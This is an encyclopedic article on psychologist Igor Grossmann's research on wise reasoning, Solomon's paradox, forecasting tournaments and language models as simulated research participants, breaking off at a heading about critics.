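# Igor Grossmann: career and research on wisdom, forecasting and artificial intelligence

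## Education and doctoral research on wise reasoning, to 2012

Igor Grossmann is a professor of psychology at the University of Waterloo in Canada, where he directs the Wisdom and Culture Lab. He studies how people reason about social problems that have no clear right answer. His central question is what good judgment looks like when nobody can calculate the answer. Because that question now applies to machines too, he has also written about artificial intelligence since 2023, mostly with co-authors. His University of Waterloo profile page, *Igor Grossmann*, lists both wise reasoning and "AI-augmented cognition" among his lab's current topics.

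### From Freiburg to Michigan

According to the University of Waterloo's *People Profiles*, Grossmann studied at the University of Freiburg in Germany and then at the University of Michigan. He arrived in Michigan in 2005 for a doctorate in social psychology. In an interview for Evidence-Based Wisdom's *Wisdom Profiles*, he said he came because of Richard Nisbett's work on culture and reasoning. Nisbett, a social psychologist, contrasts analytic thinkers, who pick out an object, put it in a category and apply rules to it, with holistic thinkers, who look at the surroundings and at how things relate. Dialectical thinking, which is part of the holistic style, means expecting change and tolerating contradictions. Cross-cultural psychologists link the holistic style with East Asia and the analytic style with the West.

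Nisbett became Grossmann's adviser. From 2010 to 2011 Grossmann held a fellowship from LIFE, a Max Planck research school on the life course, according to its alumni page *Igor Grossmann*. In January 2012 he completed his dissertation, *Getting Wisdom: Aging, Culture and Perspective*, which contains seven studies.

Psychologists had done little experimental work on wisdom when Grossmann began studying it. The main exception was the Berlin Wisdom Paradigm of Paul Baltes and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute in Berlin. They defined wisdom as knowledge that helps with life problems. This meant knowing that circumstances vary and change over a lifetime, that people and groups hold different values, and that life is uncertain in ways a person can learn to manage. To measure it, they scored people's answers to very short dilemmas, such as what a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married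 right away should consider and do. Baltes's group found that wisdom rises little after young adulthood, contrary to the common belief that it comes with age.

Grossmann had two complaints about this result. Most of the Berlin participants were well educated and none of the samples was clearly representative, so recruitment could have skewed the comparison of old and young. The dilemmas were also only one or two lines long, which left out social detail that a wise person would presumably want to know. He was sceptical too of questionnaires that ask people to rate themselves on qualities such as self-insight, because someone who rates herself highly may be wise or may lack the self-insight to see that she isn't. Still, he told Evidence-Based Wisdom that he was "greatly indebted" to the Berlin group.

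Grossmann came to the subject from Nisbett's side of the field. In the same interview, he recalled noticing that dialectical thinking resembled what developmental psychologists, and philosophers before them, had described as the core of wisdom. If the two overlap, wisdom should differ between cultures as thinking styles do, a prediction psychologists can test.

### Defining and scoring wise reasoning

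People reason wisely, in Grossmann's sense, when they approach a hard social problem with humility, consider other viewpoints, expect change and seek compromise. Intellectual humility is awareness of the limits of one's knowledge. It is a form of metacognition, the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking, because people must inspect their knowledge to notice gaps in it.

The dissertation splits wise reasoning into six aspects:

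- taking the perspectives of the people in the conflict
- recognising that things are likely to change
- seeing several ways the conflict could unfold
- recognising uncertainty and the limits of one's knowledge
- looking for a compromise
- looking for, or predicting, a resolution of the conflict

Grossmann and his colleagues took candidate strategies for the list from earlier scholars and checked them against what ordinary people said about social dilemmas. They dropped any that hardly ever came up.

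To measure wise reasoning, the researchers have a participant read about a conflict, and an interviewer asks what will happen next and why. The researchers transcribe the recording and remove anything that reveals the participant's age. Two trained raters, who do not know the hypothesis, then score each of the six aspects from 1 (not at all) to 3 (a great deal). The average is the wisdom score.

In an invented example, a town plans to turn a football pitch into a car park, which market traders want and the young players' parents oppose. One person predicts, "Neither side will back down. It'll just go on like that, people don't change." A rater might give that answer 1 on every aspect. Another person says, "I don't know the town. The traders worry about customers, the parents about kids with nowhere to play. Maybe they settle on parking for market days only, maybe it goes to a vote. In five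 years it could all look different." The rater might give this answer 3 for perspectives, compromise, multiple outcomes and change, and 2 for the limits of knowledge and for resolution, an average of about 2.7.

The score does not depend on whether the prediction comes true. Someone who understands a conflict well and correctly predicts its outcome without qualification can score lower than someone who hedges out of habit. The method measures how people reason but does not test whether reasoning that way brings them closer to the truth.

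### Older Americans and other people's conflicts

Grossmann, Nisbett and four co-authors published the first results in the journal PNAS in 2010 as *Reasoning about social conflicts improves into old age*. The dissertation covers the same work in more detail. The team approached randomly chosen households in Washtenaw County, Michigan, which includes middle-class Ann Arbor and working-class Ypsilanti. A little over half of the eligible people agreed to take part, giving a sample of 247 adults aged 25 to 93. The sample was whiter and better educated than the United States as a whole, but ranged from the non-working poor to the wealthy.

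In the first study, participants read three made-up newspaper articles about conflicts between groups in unfamiliar places. In one, Kyrgyz immigrants in Tajikistan want to keep their customs, while the Tajiks want them to assimilate. One high-scoring answer included the admission "I don't know too much about the Tajiks and their national pride."

Older people scored higher on all six aspects. The standardised effect of age on the overall score was 0.51, meaning that a difference of one standard deviation in age went with about half a standard deviation in wisdom. Age alone accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation between people, which is a lot for a psychological study of this kind. Young and middle-aged adults barely differed, and the increase came after 60.

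Within a year the team invited the same people back to read three real letters to the advice column "Dear Abby", about trouble between siblings, friends and spouses. Age again had an effect, but a much smaller one (0.21, or about 4 per cent of the variation). Older people had no clear advantage in recognising uncertainty or in looking for a resolution. The six aspects were also less consistent with one another than in the first study (a reliability of 0.56, against 0.71). The main finding therefore rests mostly on conflicts between groups in faraway places.

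Grossmann tested several simple alternative explanations for the age effect. Older people talked for longer, and longer answers scored higher, but the effect remained when he controlled for length. It also remained when he controlled for education, social class and intelligence. This is striking because older participants did worse on tests of mental speed and, in the first study, wandered off topic more. Academics scored no higher than other people with postgraduate degrees, so retired Ann Arbor professors did not account for the result either.

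To check whether the raters were measuring wisdom or just one research group's idea of it, Grossmann asked 141 members of a wisdom research network based at the University of Chicago, most of them academics, to rank answers from the two studies without seeing the scores. They ranked the high scorers' answers as wiser for five of the six stories and saw no difference for the letter about spouses. The check was useful but easy to pass, because each expert compared only four answers, which Grossmann had drawn from well above and well below the average. It provides little evidence about the many people in between.

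Grossmann and his co-authors suggested in *PNAS* that older people be given key roles in legal decisions, counselling and negotiations between groups. This goes well beyond the data, because the participants talked about strangers' conflicts with nothing at stake, and nobody observed them settling one. Grossmann and Kross (2014) later narrowed the claim in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, finding no age difference when people reasoned about personal conflicts. Rakoczy (2017) concluded that perspective-taking stays fairly stable through most of adulthood when the task favours neither young nor old, but allowed that real-life social conflicts may bring out an improvement with age.

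Another study in the dissertation followed up the same Michigan participants to see whether wise reasoning is associated with well-being. People with higher wise-reasoning scores brooded less, had better relationships and were somewhat more satisfied with their lives, though they did not report more positive feelings day to day. Intelligence scores were almost unrelated to well-being. Grossmann suspected that wise reasoning leads to well-being rather than the reverse, but wrote that strong causal claims would need research that follows people over time.

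### Japan and the United States

Nisbett's influence is clearest in the second published study. In *Aging and Wisdom* (*Psychological Science*, 2012), Grossmann, Karasawa, Izumi and colleagues compared 186 adults from the Tokyo area with 225 Americans, aged 25 to 75. They reasoned that Japanese upbringing stresses harmony and teaches people early to head off conflict, while Americans face more open conflict and may keep learning from it for decades. If so, young Japanese should reason more wisely than young Americans, and Americans' reasoning should improve more with age.

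The Tokyo participants read the same stories in Japanese, with Japanese names in the personal letters. To check that raters in the two countries used the same standard, one rater from each country scored 50 translated answers from the other, and they agreed 80 per cent of the time.

The correlations between age and wisdom score came out as follows:

| Type of conflict | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
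| Between groups | 0.53 | −0.01 |
| Between individuals | 0.24 | −0.06 |

In Japan, age made no difference to scores. Young and middle-aged Japanese outscored Americans of the same age on both kinds of conflict. Older Americans did better than older Japanese on conflicts between groups, but older Japanese still did better on conflicts between individuals.

According to the dissertation, the 225 Americans were a subset of the Michigan participants from the earlier studies, so only the Japanese data are new. The American results are therefore not new evidence that wisdom rises with age. The explanation for the pattern is still a conjecture, because the paper reports no measure of how much conflict participants had experienced.

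The exception was conflict resolution, which Americans of every age mentioned more often than Japanese did. Grossmann and colleagues conceded that an explicit focus on resolution may not be a universal part of wise reasoning. Other items on the list may similarly favour Japanese participants. Expecting change and weighing several viewpoints are close to the dialectical thinking that Nisbett's field associates with East Asia, so part of the Japanese lead could come from what the researchers chose to count. However, the list's items also appear in Western philosophy and in the Berlin model.

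More recent evidence from China weakly supports the same pattern. In *Awe and Wise Reasoning*, Chinese participants averaged 4.02 on wise reasoning and Americans averaged 3.67, but culture explained only about 2 per cent of the variation, and the measures were only partly comparable between the two countries.

In the 2012 paper, a person's scores on one story were only weakly related to their scores on the next, with average correlations between 0.15 and 0.18. Someone who reasoned wisely about oil on a Pacific island could easily reason poorly about immigration to Tajikistan. Averaging over the stories gives a usable score for comparing groups, but it hides how much wise reasoning varies between situations. These weak correlations have received less attention than the paper's other results, but they may matter more for Grossmann's later work.

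### Ageing or generation

Both papers use a cross-sectional design, which compares people of different ages at a single time. A 70-year-old has lived 40 years longer than a 30-year-old interviewed in the same year, but also grew up in a different era, with different schools, media and ideas about how to treat other people. If the older person reasons more wisely, either difference could be the reason, and controlling for education or intelligence will not separate the two.

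Grossmann told Evidence-Based Wisdom that most developmental work on wisdom either failed to examine the process of reasoning or was cross-sectional, and so could not separate the effect of experience from that of growing up in a different era. In his dissertation, he addressed one version of this problem, the claim that young Americans are a self-absorbed "Generation Me". He argued that the evidence for such a change was mixed, and that the change could not explain why people over 60 also outscored the middle-aged.

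That is a fair answer to the "Generation Me" explanation, but some other generational difference could still account for the results. Americans over 60 in a study published in 2010 were born by about 1950, and something about that generation could set it apart from everyone younger. The Japanese results help a little. If growing old were enough to make people wiser, it should have done so in Tokyo too, so the cause is probably something particular to American lives. The data don't show whether that is decades of handling conflict or a childhood before 1950. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for many years, or repeat the interviews with later generations once they reach the same age.

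The last two experiments in the dissertation avoid the problem because they randomly assigned people to different ways of thinking about their own future. Grossmann and Ethan Kross, a Michigan psychologist, tested self-distancing, or thinking about one's own problems as an outside observer would. Kross called the results "a promising way for people to reason wisely" in the University of Michigan's *Cultivating wisdom* (2011).

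## The Wisdom and Culture Lab at Waterloo and its research on wisdom, from 2012

After finishing his doctorate in January 2012, Grossmann moved to the University of Waterloo, and by 2014 he was publishing from its psychology department. He was an associate professor when Evidence-Based Wisdom interviewed him around 2016. Ontario's public-sector salary disclosure lists him as an associate professor for 2022 and a professor for 2023.

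Grossmann's Wisdom and Culture Lab studies how people make wise decisions in everyday life, across cultures and over time. Its members run surveys and experiments and build computational models. According to the lab's University of Waterloo page, they preregister their studies, recording their predictions and methods in advance, and share their code so that others can check the results.

The Humboldt Foundation lists Grossmann's main honours. He received the Association for Psychological Science's Rising Star Award in 2015, the USERN Prize for social sciences in 2018, and both the SAGE Young Scholar Award and the American Psychological Foundation's Joseph B. Gittler Award in 2019. He became a fellow of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology in 2022 and a member of the College of the Royal Society of Canada in 2023. In 2026 the foundation gave him its Humboldt Research Award. His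 host is the psychologist Karl Christoph Klauer in Freiburg, where Grossmann first studied, and the sponsorship began on 1 May. According to his university profile, he is editor-in-chief of the journal *Psychological Inquiry* and co-hosts the *On Wisdom* podcast. His co-host, Charles Cassidy, runs Evidence-Based Wisdom.

### Solomon's paradox

Grossmann and Kross gave the name "Solomon's paradox" to people's tendency to reason more wisely about other people's problems than about their own. The name refers to King Solomon, who was famous for his good advice to others but managed his own life badly. They tested the idea in three experiments with 693 participants.

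In the first study, 104 Michigan students, all in relationships, imagined that either their own partner or their best friend's partner had been unfaithful. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how important it was to know more about the circumstances and to look for a compromise, and how far they had considered the other people's perspectives. They also listed ways the relationship might develop, and judges counted these. The students who thought about a friend scored higher, and the difference between the groups accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores.

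The second experiment added self-distancing. Another 120 students imagined the same infidelity, but Grossmann and Kross asked half of them to think it through using "I" and "me", and the other half to use a name and "he" or "she". Frank and MacDonald (2018) later reanalysed the data, and their check of the published graph gives these approximate average scores, where zero is the average for the whole group:

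| Whose problem | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|
| One's own | −0.58 | 0.15 |
| A friend's | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Students who thought about their own partner in the first person reasoned much less wisely than the other students. Those who referred to themselves by name reasoned about as wisely as those who thought about a friend.

For the third experiment, Grossmann and Kross recruited 469 American adults online, aged either 20 to 40 or 60 to 80, and used a story about betrayal by someone close. Both age groups again reasoned more wisely about other people's problems than about their own, but this difference now accounted for only 5 per cent of the variation. Self-distancing also helped, but accounted for just 1.5 per cent.

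The paper's title says that self-distancing "eliminates" the gap, which is more than the data support. In the third experiment, people who distanced themselves from their own problem still scored slightly lower than people who reasoned about someone else's, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.071). Grossmann and Kross pooled their results and estimated the remaining gap at 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.98 to 1.28, which is wide enough to include no gap or a very large one.

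The questions also have weaknesses. A student who sees no point in compromising with an unfaithful partner scores lower, even though leaving might be a sound decision. The question closest to intellectual humility asked people how certain they were of their answers. In the third experiment, responses to it did not correlate with responses to the other questions, so the researchers dropped it from the score.

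### Attempts to repeat the result

Frank and MacDonald checked the calculations of the second experiment without running a new one. At first, they could not identify one of the variables in the data file or tell how the original analysis had handled missing answers. With Grossmann and Kross's help and their original code, a colleague reproduced all the published values.

Several groups have since run new experiments. Lin, Zheng and Wang (2023), in *Do bystanders always see more than the players?*, pooled 20 samples from six studies, including the original. On average, people scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on other people's problems than on their own (95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.42). The effect looks real but small, and even this figure may be too high. Samples of under 100 people showed a gap of 0.48, against 0.22 in larger ones, which would be expected if small studies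 were published mostly when they found an effect. Lin and colleagues did not test for publication bias because they had so few studies.

The choice of questions made an even bigger difference. Studies that used questions like those from 2014 found a gap of 0.61, but four of the five samples behind that figure come from the 2014 paper. The other 15 samples, which used a later questionnaire, averaged 0.23. The effect outside the original experiments is probably closer to 0.23.

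Results from China are mixed. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2022), in *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon's Paradox*, found the effect again among 399 participants. In *Awe and Wise Reasoning*, published in November 2026, researchers asked people to recall real conflicts instead of imagining one. In the first study, Americans averaged 3.58 out of 5 on their own conflicts and 3.74 on a friend's. Chinese participants averaged 3.92 and 3.97, not a reliable difference. The second study showed a similar pattern. In the third, Chinese participants who had just described an ordinary day scored 4.05 on their own conflicts and 4.02 on a friend's. The paradox appeared only among those who had first recalled an awe-inspiring experience.

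That is a failure to replicate the paradox in China under ordinary conditions. But a direct test in the first study found no significant difference between the countries (p = 0.33), and Lin and colleagues found no significant cultural difference either, so the failure doesn't show that the paradox is specific to the West. The effect may be small everywhere and easy to miss. Fengyan Wang of Nanjing Normal University co-wrote the meta-analysis and both Chinese papers, so the three are not independent.

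To explain Solomon's paradox, Grossmann and Kross drew partly on construal level theory, which holds that psychological distance makes people think more abstractly. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at a meeting of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, repeated 20 published studies of the theory with much larger samples, and 19 failed to replicate. The audit did not test Solomon's paradox, which could be real even if this explanation of it is wrong.

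### A month of diaries in the third person

Grossmann told Evidence-Based Wisdom that it was still unclear whether self-distancing would work outside the laboratory. Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues tested this with two diary experiments in *Training for Wisdom* (2021).

In the first study, 149 people in Ontario, mostly students, agreed to keep an online diary for four weeks. Each day they described a social event, preferably an unpleasant one, and wrote down their thoughts about it. The researchers randomly assigned them to write in the first person or the third, so that someone called Chris in the third-person group would write "Chris thinks" and "Chris feels". A week before and a week after the diary, participants came to the laboratory and wrote about a recent conflict or irritating encounter they had had. Two raters scored those texts for wise reasoning from 1 to 5, without knowing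 which participants had kept their diaries in the third person.

The third-person group improved by about 0.13 points and the first-person group by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The difference between the two gains was statistically significant (p = 0.007), but the difference between the groups' scores after the training was not (p = 0.32). The third-person group had started slightly lower, so part of its gain was catching up. Participants completed only about nine training sessions on average, because on many days nothing suitable had happened to them.

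The improvement came from three of the five aspects the raters scored: intellectual humility, consideration of other perspectives and the search for a resolution. Recognition of change and the search for compromise stayed about the same. Grossmann and colleagues also looked for signs that people had come to see themselves as part of a larger whole, by measuring how often they used words such as "us" and "our" relative to "me" and "mine". This shift accounted for about 14 per cent of the improvement.

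For the second experiment, which was larger and shorter, the researchers recruited Americans and Canadians online and asked them to keep a diary for a week. The final sample was 406. This time a third group received no instructions about pronouns. All three groups improved, the third-person writers by 0.31 points, the first-person writers by 0.16 and the group without pronoun instructions by 0.13. The third-person group also finished ahead of both others, by a barely significant margin (p = 0.045 in each case).

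About half of the gain in the second experiment therefore did not come from using the third person. Keeping a diary might help in itself, or people might write better answers the second time they face the same task. The design cannot separate these possibilities, because every participant kept a diary. Participants took the final test one day after the training ended, so the experiment shows little about how long the benefit lasts.

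Grossmann and colleagues described the effects as small to moderate, with correlations from 0.12 to 0.27. In the second experiment, the third-person group's gain in perspective-taking was 0.27, the top of that range, while both control groups gained 0.21. After the training, the overall difference between the third-person writers and each control group was 0.08. The benefit is modest, though the technique is free and takes a few minutes a day. The researchers wrote that confidence in the findings must wait for independent replication.

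### Wisdom within one person

If changing a pronoun can shift how wisely someone reasons, wisdom can't be entirely a fixed trait. Grossmann developed this argument in *Wisdom in Context* (2017), claiming that wisdom varies within a person as well as between people. He told Evidence-Based Wisdom that even people famous for their wisdom showed it more in some contexts than in others.

In the comparison with Japan, a person's score on one story hardly predicted their score on the next, which fits this view. The first diary experiment fits it too. The correlation between a person's two laboratory scores, about six weeks apart, was 0.48, so stable differences between people accounted for only 23 per cent of the variation. But low correlations could mean that situations shape reasoning, or that a score based on a paragraph or two of writing is imprecise.

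Better evidence comes from finding that particular situations predictably raise or lower wisdom. Solomon's paradox is one example. Another comes from a 2016 study of everyday difficulties by Grossmann, Gerlach and Denissen, in which people showed more intellectual humility when friends or co-workers were involved than when they were alone. Grossmann called that evidence "very preliminary".

In practice, this means changing situations as well as people. Courts and hospitals already have conflict-of-interest rules because people judge badly when they have something at stake. Grossmann suggested extending the idea to everyday life, for instance with phone apps that remind people to take an observer's view or ask a friend before deciding.

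His view also led to a different way of measuring wisdom. Justin Brienza, Grossmann and others developed the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, the later questionnaire in the meta-analysis. Its 21 questions ask people how they dealt with one specific conflict rather than what they are like in general. This reduces self-flattery somewhat, but the scale still relies on people rating their own reasoning, a method Grossmann had criticised in earlier questionnaires.

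Grossmann, Eibach and two colleagues also studied what ordinary people count as good judgement, comparing what they mean by "rational" and "reasonable" in *Folk standards of sound judgment* (*Science Advances*, 2020). People tended to see a rational person as someone who applies abstract logic to get what they want, and a reasonable person as someone who considers the circumstances and is fair to others. In a game where one player decides how to split some money with a stranger, they expected a rational player to keep more and a reasonable one to share more. Economists usually treat rationality as the standard for good decisions, but wise reasoning, as Grossmann scores it, is much closer to being reasonable.

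### The common model and its critics

Grossmann had joked to Evidence-Based Wisdom that the main challenge in his field was getting wisdom researchers into the same room and making them agree on something. In July 2019, a group of them met in Toronto to seek agreement. They had good reason to, since the field's measures overlap only loosely and two researchers reporting results about "wisdom" could be studying fairly different things. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* reports correlations of only 0.19 to 0.39 between the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale and other measures of wisdom.

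Drawing on a survey of researchers as well as the meeting, Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues (2020), in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World*, proposed what they called the common wisdom model. They defined wisdom as the "morally-grounded application of metacognition to reasoning and problem-solving". The definition has two parts:

- **Perspectival metacognition** is the set of skills that people use to manage and combine several perspectives on a situation. It includes intellectual humility, attention to the wider context and balancing different people's interests.
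- **Moral grounding**, or moral aspirations, means caring about the good of others and having attitudes such as compassion.

The model needs both. A skilled swindler may understand his victim's point of view very well and know exactly where his own knowledge runs out, but nobody would call him wise. A kind person who never questions her own view of a family quarrel means well but lacks metacognition. Grossmann emphasized metacognition again in his 2025 paper on AI with Samuel Johnson and others.

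*Psychological Inquiry* published the model with nine critical commentaries. Judith Glück, a wisdom researcher at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria, agreed that morally grounded metacognition is at the core of wisdom. But in *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life* (2020), she argued that the model describes wise reasoning and leaves out much of what wise behaviour requires. She gave herself as an example, writing that after 20 years of research she could answer someone else's problem in a way that would probably score well, but that she still yelled and slammed doors during some family conflicts and pointless meetings.

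In her view, the common model leaves out emotion. To act wisely when a marriage is breaking up, people have to notice and accept their anger or shame and control it well enough not to make things worse. Even the metacognition in the model depends on this, because admitting one's own part in a quarrel hurts. She pointed to a 2010 survey in which 30 experts rated possible components of wisdom from 1 to 9. Empathy averaged 8.3 and emotional regulation 8.0, but neither is a separate part of the common model.

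Glück suspected the method was responsible, because a model built from what most researchers agree on will leave out anything that only some of them study, even if it matters. She was also surprised that the paper barely described earlier models, particularly Robert Sternberg's balance theory, which had already defined wisdom as a morally grounded balancing of interests.

The model's definition of metacognition excludes theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, want and feel. In *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind*, Lees and Young (2020) argued that the model therefore can't explain how its metacognitive and moral parts work together. Moral judgement relies heavily on theory of mind, because people judge deliberate harm very differently from accidental harm. Lees and Young also wanted a more explicit account of what moral aspirations are.

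Aldwin, Igarashi and Levenson (2020) objected that the common model covers only half the subject, because it deals with *phronesis*, or practical wisdom about how to act and live, but not *sophia*, a more contemplative kind of understanding. Ancient Greek philosophers distinguished the two, and other traditions make similar distinctions.

Four of the original authors replied to Lees and Young in *A common model is essential for a cumulative science of wisdom* (2020). They addressed the main concerns by clarifying what they meant by morality and saying more about how the moral and metacognitive parts of wisdom relate. They also defended the need for shared terms, arguing that results can't build on each other when researchers use one word for different things or different words for the same thing.

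That is a good argument for having a common vocabulary, but it doesn't show that this one is complete. Glück's objection is the hardest to set aside, because Grossmann's own research supports it. In the 2014 experiments, just imagining a partner's infidelity made people reason less wisely, and real infidelity would presumably have a stronger effect. Self-distancing, which his lab uses to counter this, is also a way to calm strong feelings. Xu and colleagues found that differences in positive mood, along with self-transcendence, helped to explain Solomon's paradox. Glück's suggestion to call it a model of wise reasoning would be a small concession and would match what the authors measure.

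### Current work

Grossmann has since turned to how wisdom changes over time. *Wisdom in time* (2025), written with four co-authors, reviews theories and research practices in this area. According to the University of Waterloo's *New Publication in European Review of Social Psychology*, he and his co-authors argue that intellectual humility, open-mindedness and perspective-taking change in response to life experiences, and that social psychologists need to account for this better. Grossmann's early studies of ageing were cross-sectional, so they could not measure such changes.

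His largest current project on wisdom is the Wise Judgment Consortium, a collaboration that his lab leads. It aims to find out which building blocks of wise judgement people share across cultures, which comparisons of two countries can only begin to show. According to the University of Waterloo's page for the lab, the consortium has 15 laboratories on five continents and about 3,500 participants so far. The teams have finished collecting data for the first study, "Life's most difficult decisions". As of the latest update, they planned to close the dataset in the last quarter of 2025, then analyse it and write up the results.

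## Cultural change, forecasting and the use of AI in social science

Grossmann also studies how cultures change. In 2015 he and Michael Varnum, a cultural psychologist, published an analysis of eight signs of individualism in the United States, including individualist themes in books, unusual baby names, the share of adults living alone and the divorce rate. They found that all eight rose over the twentieth century. Of the five explanations they tested, only changes in social and economic structure reliably came before the rise in individualism. In 2017 Henri Santos, Varnum and Grossmann extended the work to 78 countries and 51 years of data. Individualism had risen in most of the countries, mainly alongside economic development, though countries still differed a great deal.

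Both studies explain changes that had already happened. Researchers who know how things turned out can usually find a theory that fits, so predicting a change in advance is a harder test. In the summer and autumn of 2020, Grossmann interviewed more than 50 scholars about how the COVID-19 pandemic would affect society, for a project called World after COVID. According to the University of Waterloo, he wanted to create a "time capsule of scientists' hopes and worries". Open-ended opinions are hard to score, but he was already running a contest that required numerical forecasts.

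### Two forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, people submit predictions and the organisers later score them against what happened. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, reported on two of them, with Grossmann as corresponding author. The teams came mostly from the social and behavioural sciences, and they forecast monthly values for up to 12 measures of American society:

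- life satisfaction, positive emotion and negative emotion, all estimated from Twitter posts
- support for Democrats, support for Republicans and political polarisation, from opinion polls
- bias against Asian Americans, bias against African Americans and stereotypes about gender and careers, each in an explicit form (what people say) and an implicit form (how quickly they pair words or pictures), from volunteers on a website called Project Implicit

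| | First tournament | Second tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 86 | 120 |
| Forecasts | 359 | 546 |
| Past data supplied | 39 months | 45 months |
| Period to forecast | May 2020 to April 2021 | November 2020 to April 2021 |

The organisers scored each forecast by dividing its average error by the average error that a very simple method, predicting that next month will be the same as this month, made on past data. Lower scores are better. If life satisfaction had changed by an average of 0.1 points a month and a team's forecasts missed by an average of 0.3, the team would score 3. In the first tournament, average scores for the 12 measures ranged from 1.04 to 5.92. These scores make the forecasts look worse than they were, because the simple method only had to predict one month ahead in the calm years before the pandemic.

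It is fairer to compare the scientists with other people who forecast the same months. The organisers gave the first tournament's data to 802 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Overall, the scientists were no more accurate than this group, though they did better on four of the twelve measures (life satisfaction, polarisation and both kinds of gender stereotype). In a Bayesian analysis, which can find evidence for "no difference" as well as for a difference, the scientists had a clear advantage only on life satisfaction.

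The paper calls the lay sample a "wisdom of the crowd" benchmark, but its main test compares the scientists' errors with those of individual lay people. Averaging many people's forecasts usually cancels some of their errors, so the lay sample's average forecast might have been harder to beat.

The organisers also simulated forecasts from three simple statistical methods: the historical average, a random walk (the latest value plus random steps similar in size to past changes) and a straight line through past data. In the first tournament, the scientists beat all three methods on only one measure, explicit gender stereotypes. In the second, they beat all three on five measures, all of racial or gender bias. But their forecasts of political polarisation had about twice the error of the straight line.

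Part of the improvement came from better information. Teams that entered both tournaments forecast the months from November 2020 to April 2021 twice, and their average score fell from 2.54 on the first attempt to 1.99 on the second, when they had data from the pandemic. Feedback on their earlier forecasts apparently didn't help, because 34 new teams did just as well.

### What marked the better forecasters

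About 40 per cent of forecasts rested on theory or intuition alone, and in the first tournament these were no better than the lay forecasts. Forecasts that used past data beat the lay ones by about 0.39 standard deviations. Simple statistical models did better than complex ones, and teams did better if they came from several disciplines, had published on the topic or had entered earlier forecasting tournaments. Teams' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

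These differences were small. A team's publications on a topic accounted for under 1 per cent of the variation in accuracy, and tournament experience for 1 per cent. All the team characteristics and strategies together accounted for about 4 per cent, so the study is only a weak guide to which social scientist to trust.

The Forecasting Collaborative gave several reasons for the poor results. Laboratory effects are often small and exaggerated in the literature, theories about individuals may not apply to whole societies, and many graduate programmes in social science don't teach prediction. The period was also unusual, and social scientists might do better in a normal year. The organisers offered no prize money, although they published rankings and offered co-authorship.

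Grossmann, Varnum, Cendri Hutcherson and David Mandel developed the argument in *When Expert Predictions Fail* (2024). They noted that social scientists predict laboratory results better than chance but struggle to predict change in the real world. They blamed oversimplified causal models, confusion between individuals and societies, and scientists' neglect of factors outside their favourite theories. They proposed following meteorology by combining general models with detailed data over time, making more precise and riskier predictions, and showing more intellectual humility. The tournaments support using data over time, but provide much less evidence about combining it with theory, because only 7 or 8 per cent of forecasts did so.

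Grossmann has also cited experts' poor record of predicting societal change in the debate about AI. In *Beyond the hype*, which he wrote alone for Academic Matters, he gave it as one reason why warnings that AI threatens human existence may be misguided "or at the very least, premature". But that record is equally a reason to distrust experts who say that AI will be safe. And the tournaments tested forecasts of monthly trends in attitudes and mood, which is a very different task from predicting what a new technology will do.

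### Language models as research participants

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. *AI and the transformation of social science research* (Grossmann, Feinberg and colleagues, 2023), a two-page article published in *Science* in June 2023, set out what LLMs could do for social science. Grossmann's five coauthors included Philip Tetlock, a University of Pennsylvania psychologist known for measuring how poorly political experts forecast.

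Their boldest suggestion was that LLMs "may supplant human participants for data collection". *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes two common ways to try this. A researcher can give an LLM characteristics such as age, gender and education, describe an experiment, and ask how such a person would respond. Or the researcher can build a "digital twin" of a real person from their past survey answers and interviews.

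Grossmann and his coauthors argued in *Science* that LLMs might give more varied answers than the usual human samples, because their training text covers so many people's experiences, and that they don't get tired or bored. The models could also stand in for people where an experiment would be harmful or impractical, as in research on online sexual predators or on group life during space travel. At a minimum, the coauthors wrote, simulated participants could generate hypotheses for researchers to confirm with people. In his own essay, Grossmann describes this more cautious use, in which researchers simulate a group, try several ways of improving its decisions, then test the most promising ones.

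All of this depends on what researchers call algorithmic fidelity. Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) defines it as how well the relationships among ideas, attitudes and contexts in a model match those in a human population. Grossmann told Axios that social scientists face the same problem with people, because they can never be sure a sample represents everyone.

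The *Science* article proposed two other roles for LLMs. An LLM could act as a confederate, the experimenter's partner in a study of social interaction. It could also drive the characters in an agent-based model, which simulates many interacting individuals to study how the group behaves. In traditional versions, each individual follows fixed rules, such as "share a story if three friends have shared it". An LLM could instead read the story and respond as a person with certain beliefs might. Researchers could then test whether asking the simulated people to judge a story's quality before sharing it slows the spread of misinformation.

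Grossmann and colleagues also described a conflict they called the scientist-humanist dilemma. A social scientist using a model to study prejudice needs it to reproduce people's prejudices, but engineers have good ethical reasons to train them out. A researcher who asked a model trained this way to play 1,000 hiring managers might conclude that discrimination had nearly vanished, when the engineers had only removed it from the model.

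This is one reason the authors wanted open-source models, and access for researchers to models that engineers have not yet fine-tuned. They also saw a trade-off between external validity, which means that a result holds outside the study, and internal validity, which means that the study can show what caused the result. They expected future LLMs trained on diverse material to have high external validity but low internal validity, because nobody can see clearly how they work. A small model trained on controlled data would have the opposite strengths. The article offered little evidence for its forecast about external validity.

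The article ends with Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows on a wall and mistake them for reality. The authors compared the writing that LLMs learn from to shadows of human experience. What people write about human behaviour may be wrong. For instance, many people believe that wisdom comes with age, so a model trained on their writing might portray grandparents as wise whether or not the belief is true.

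### Crockett and Messeri's objections

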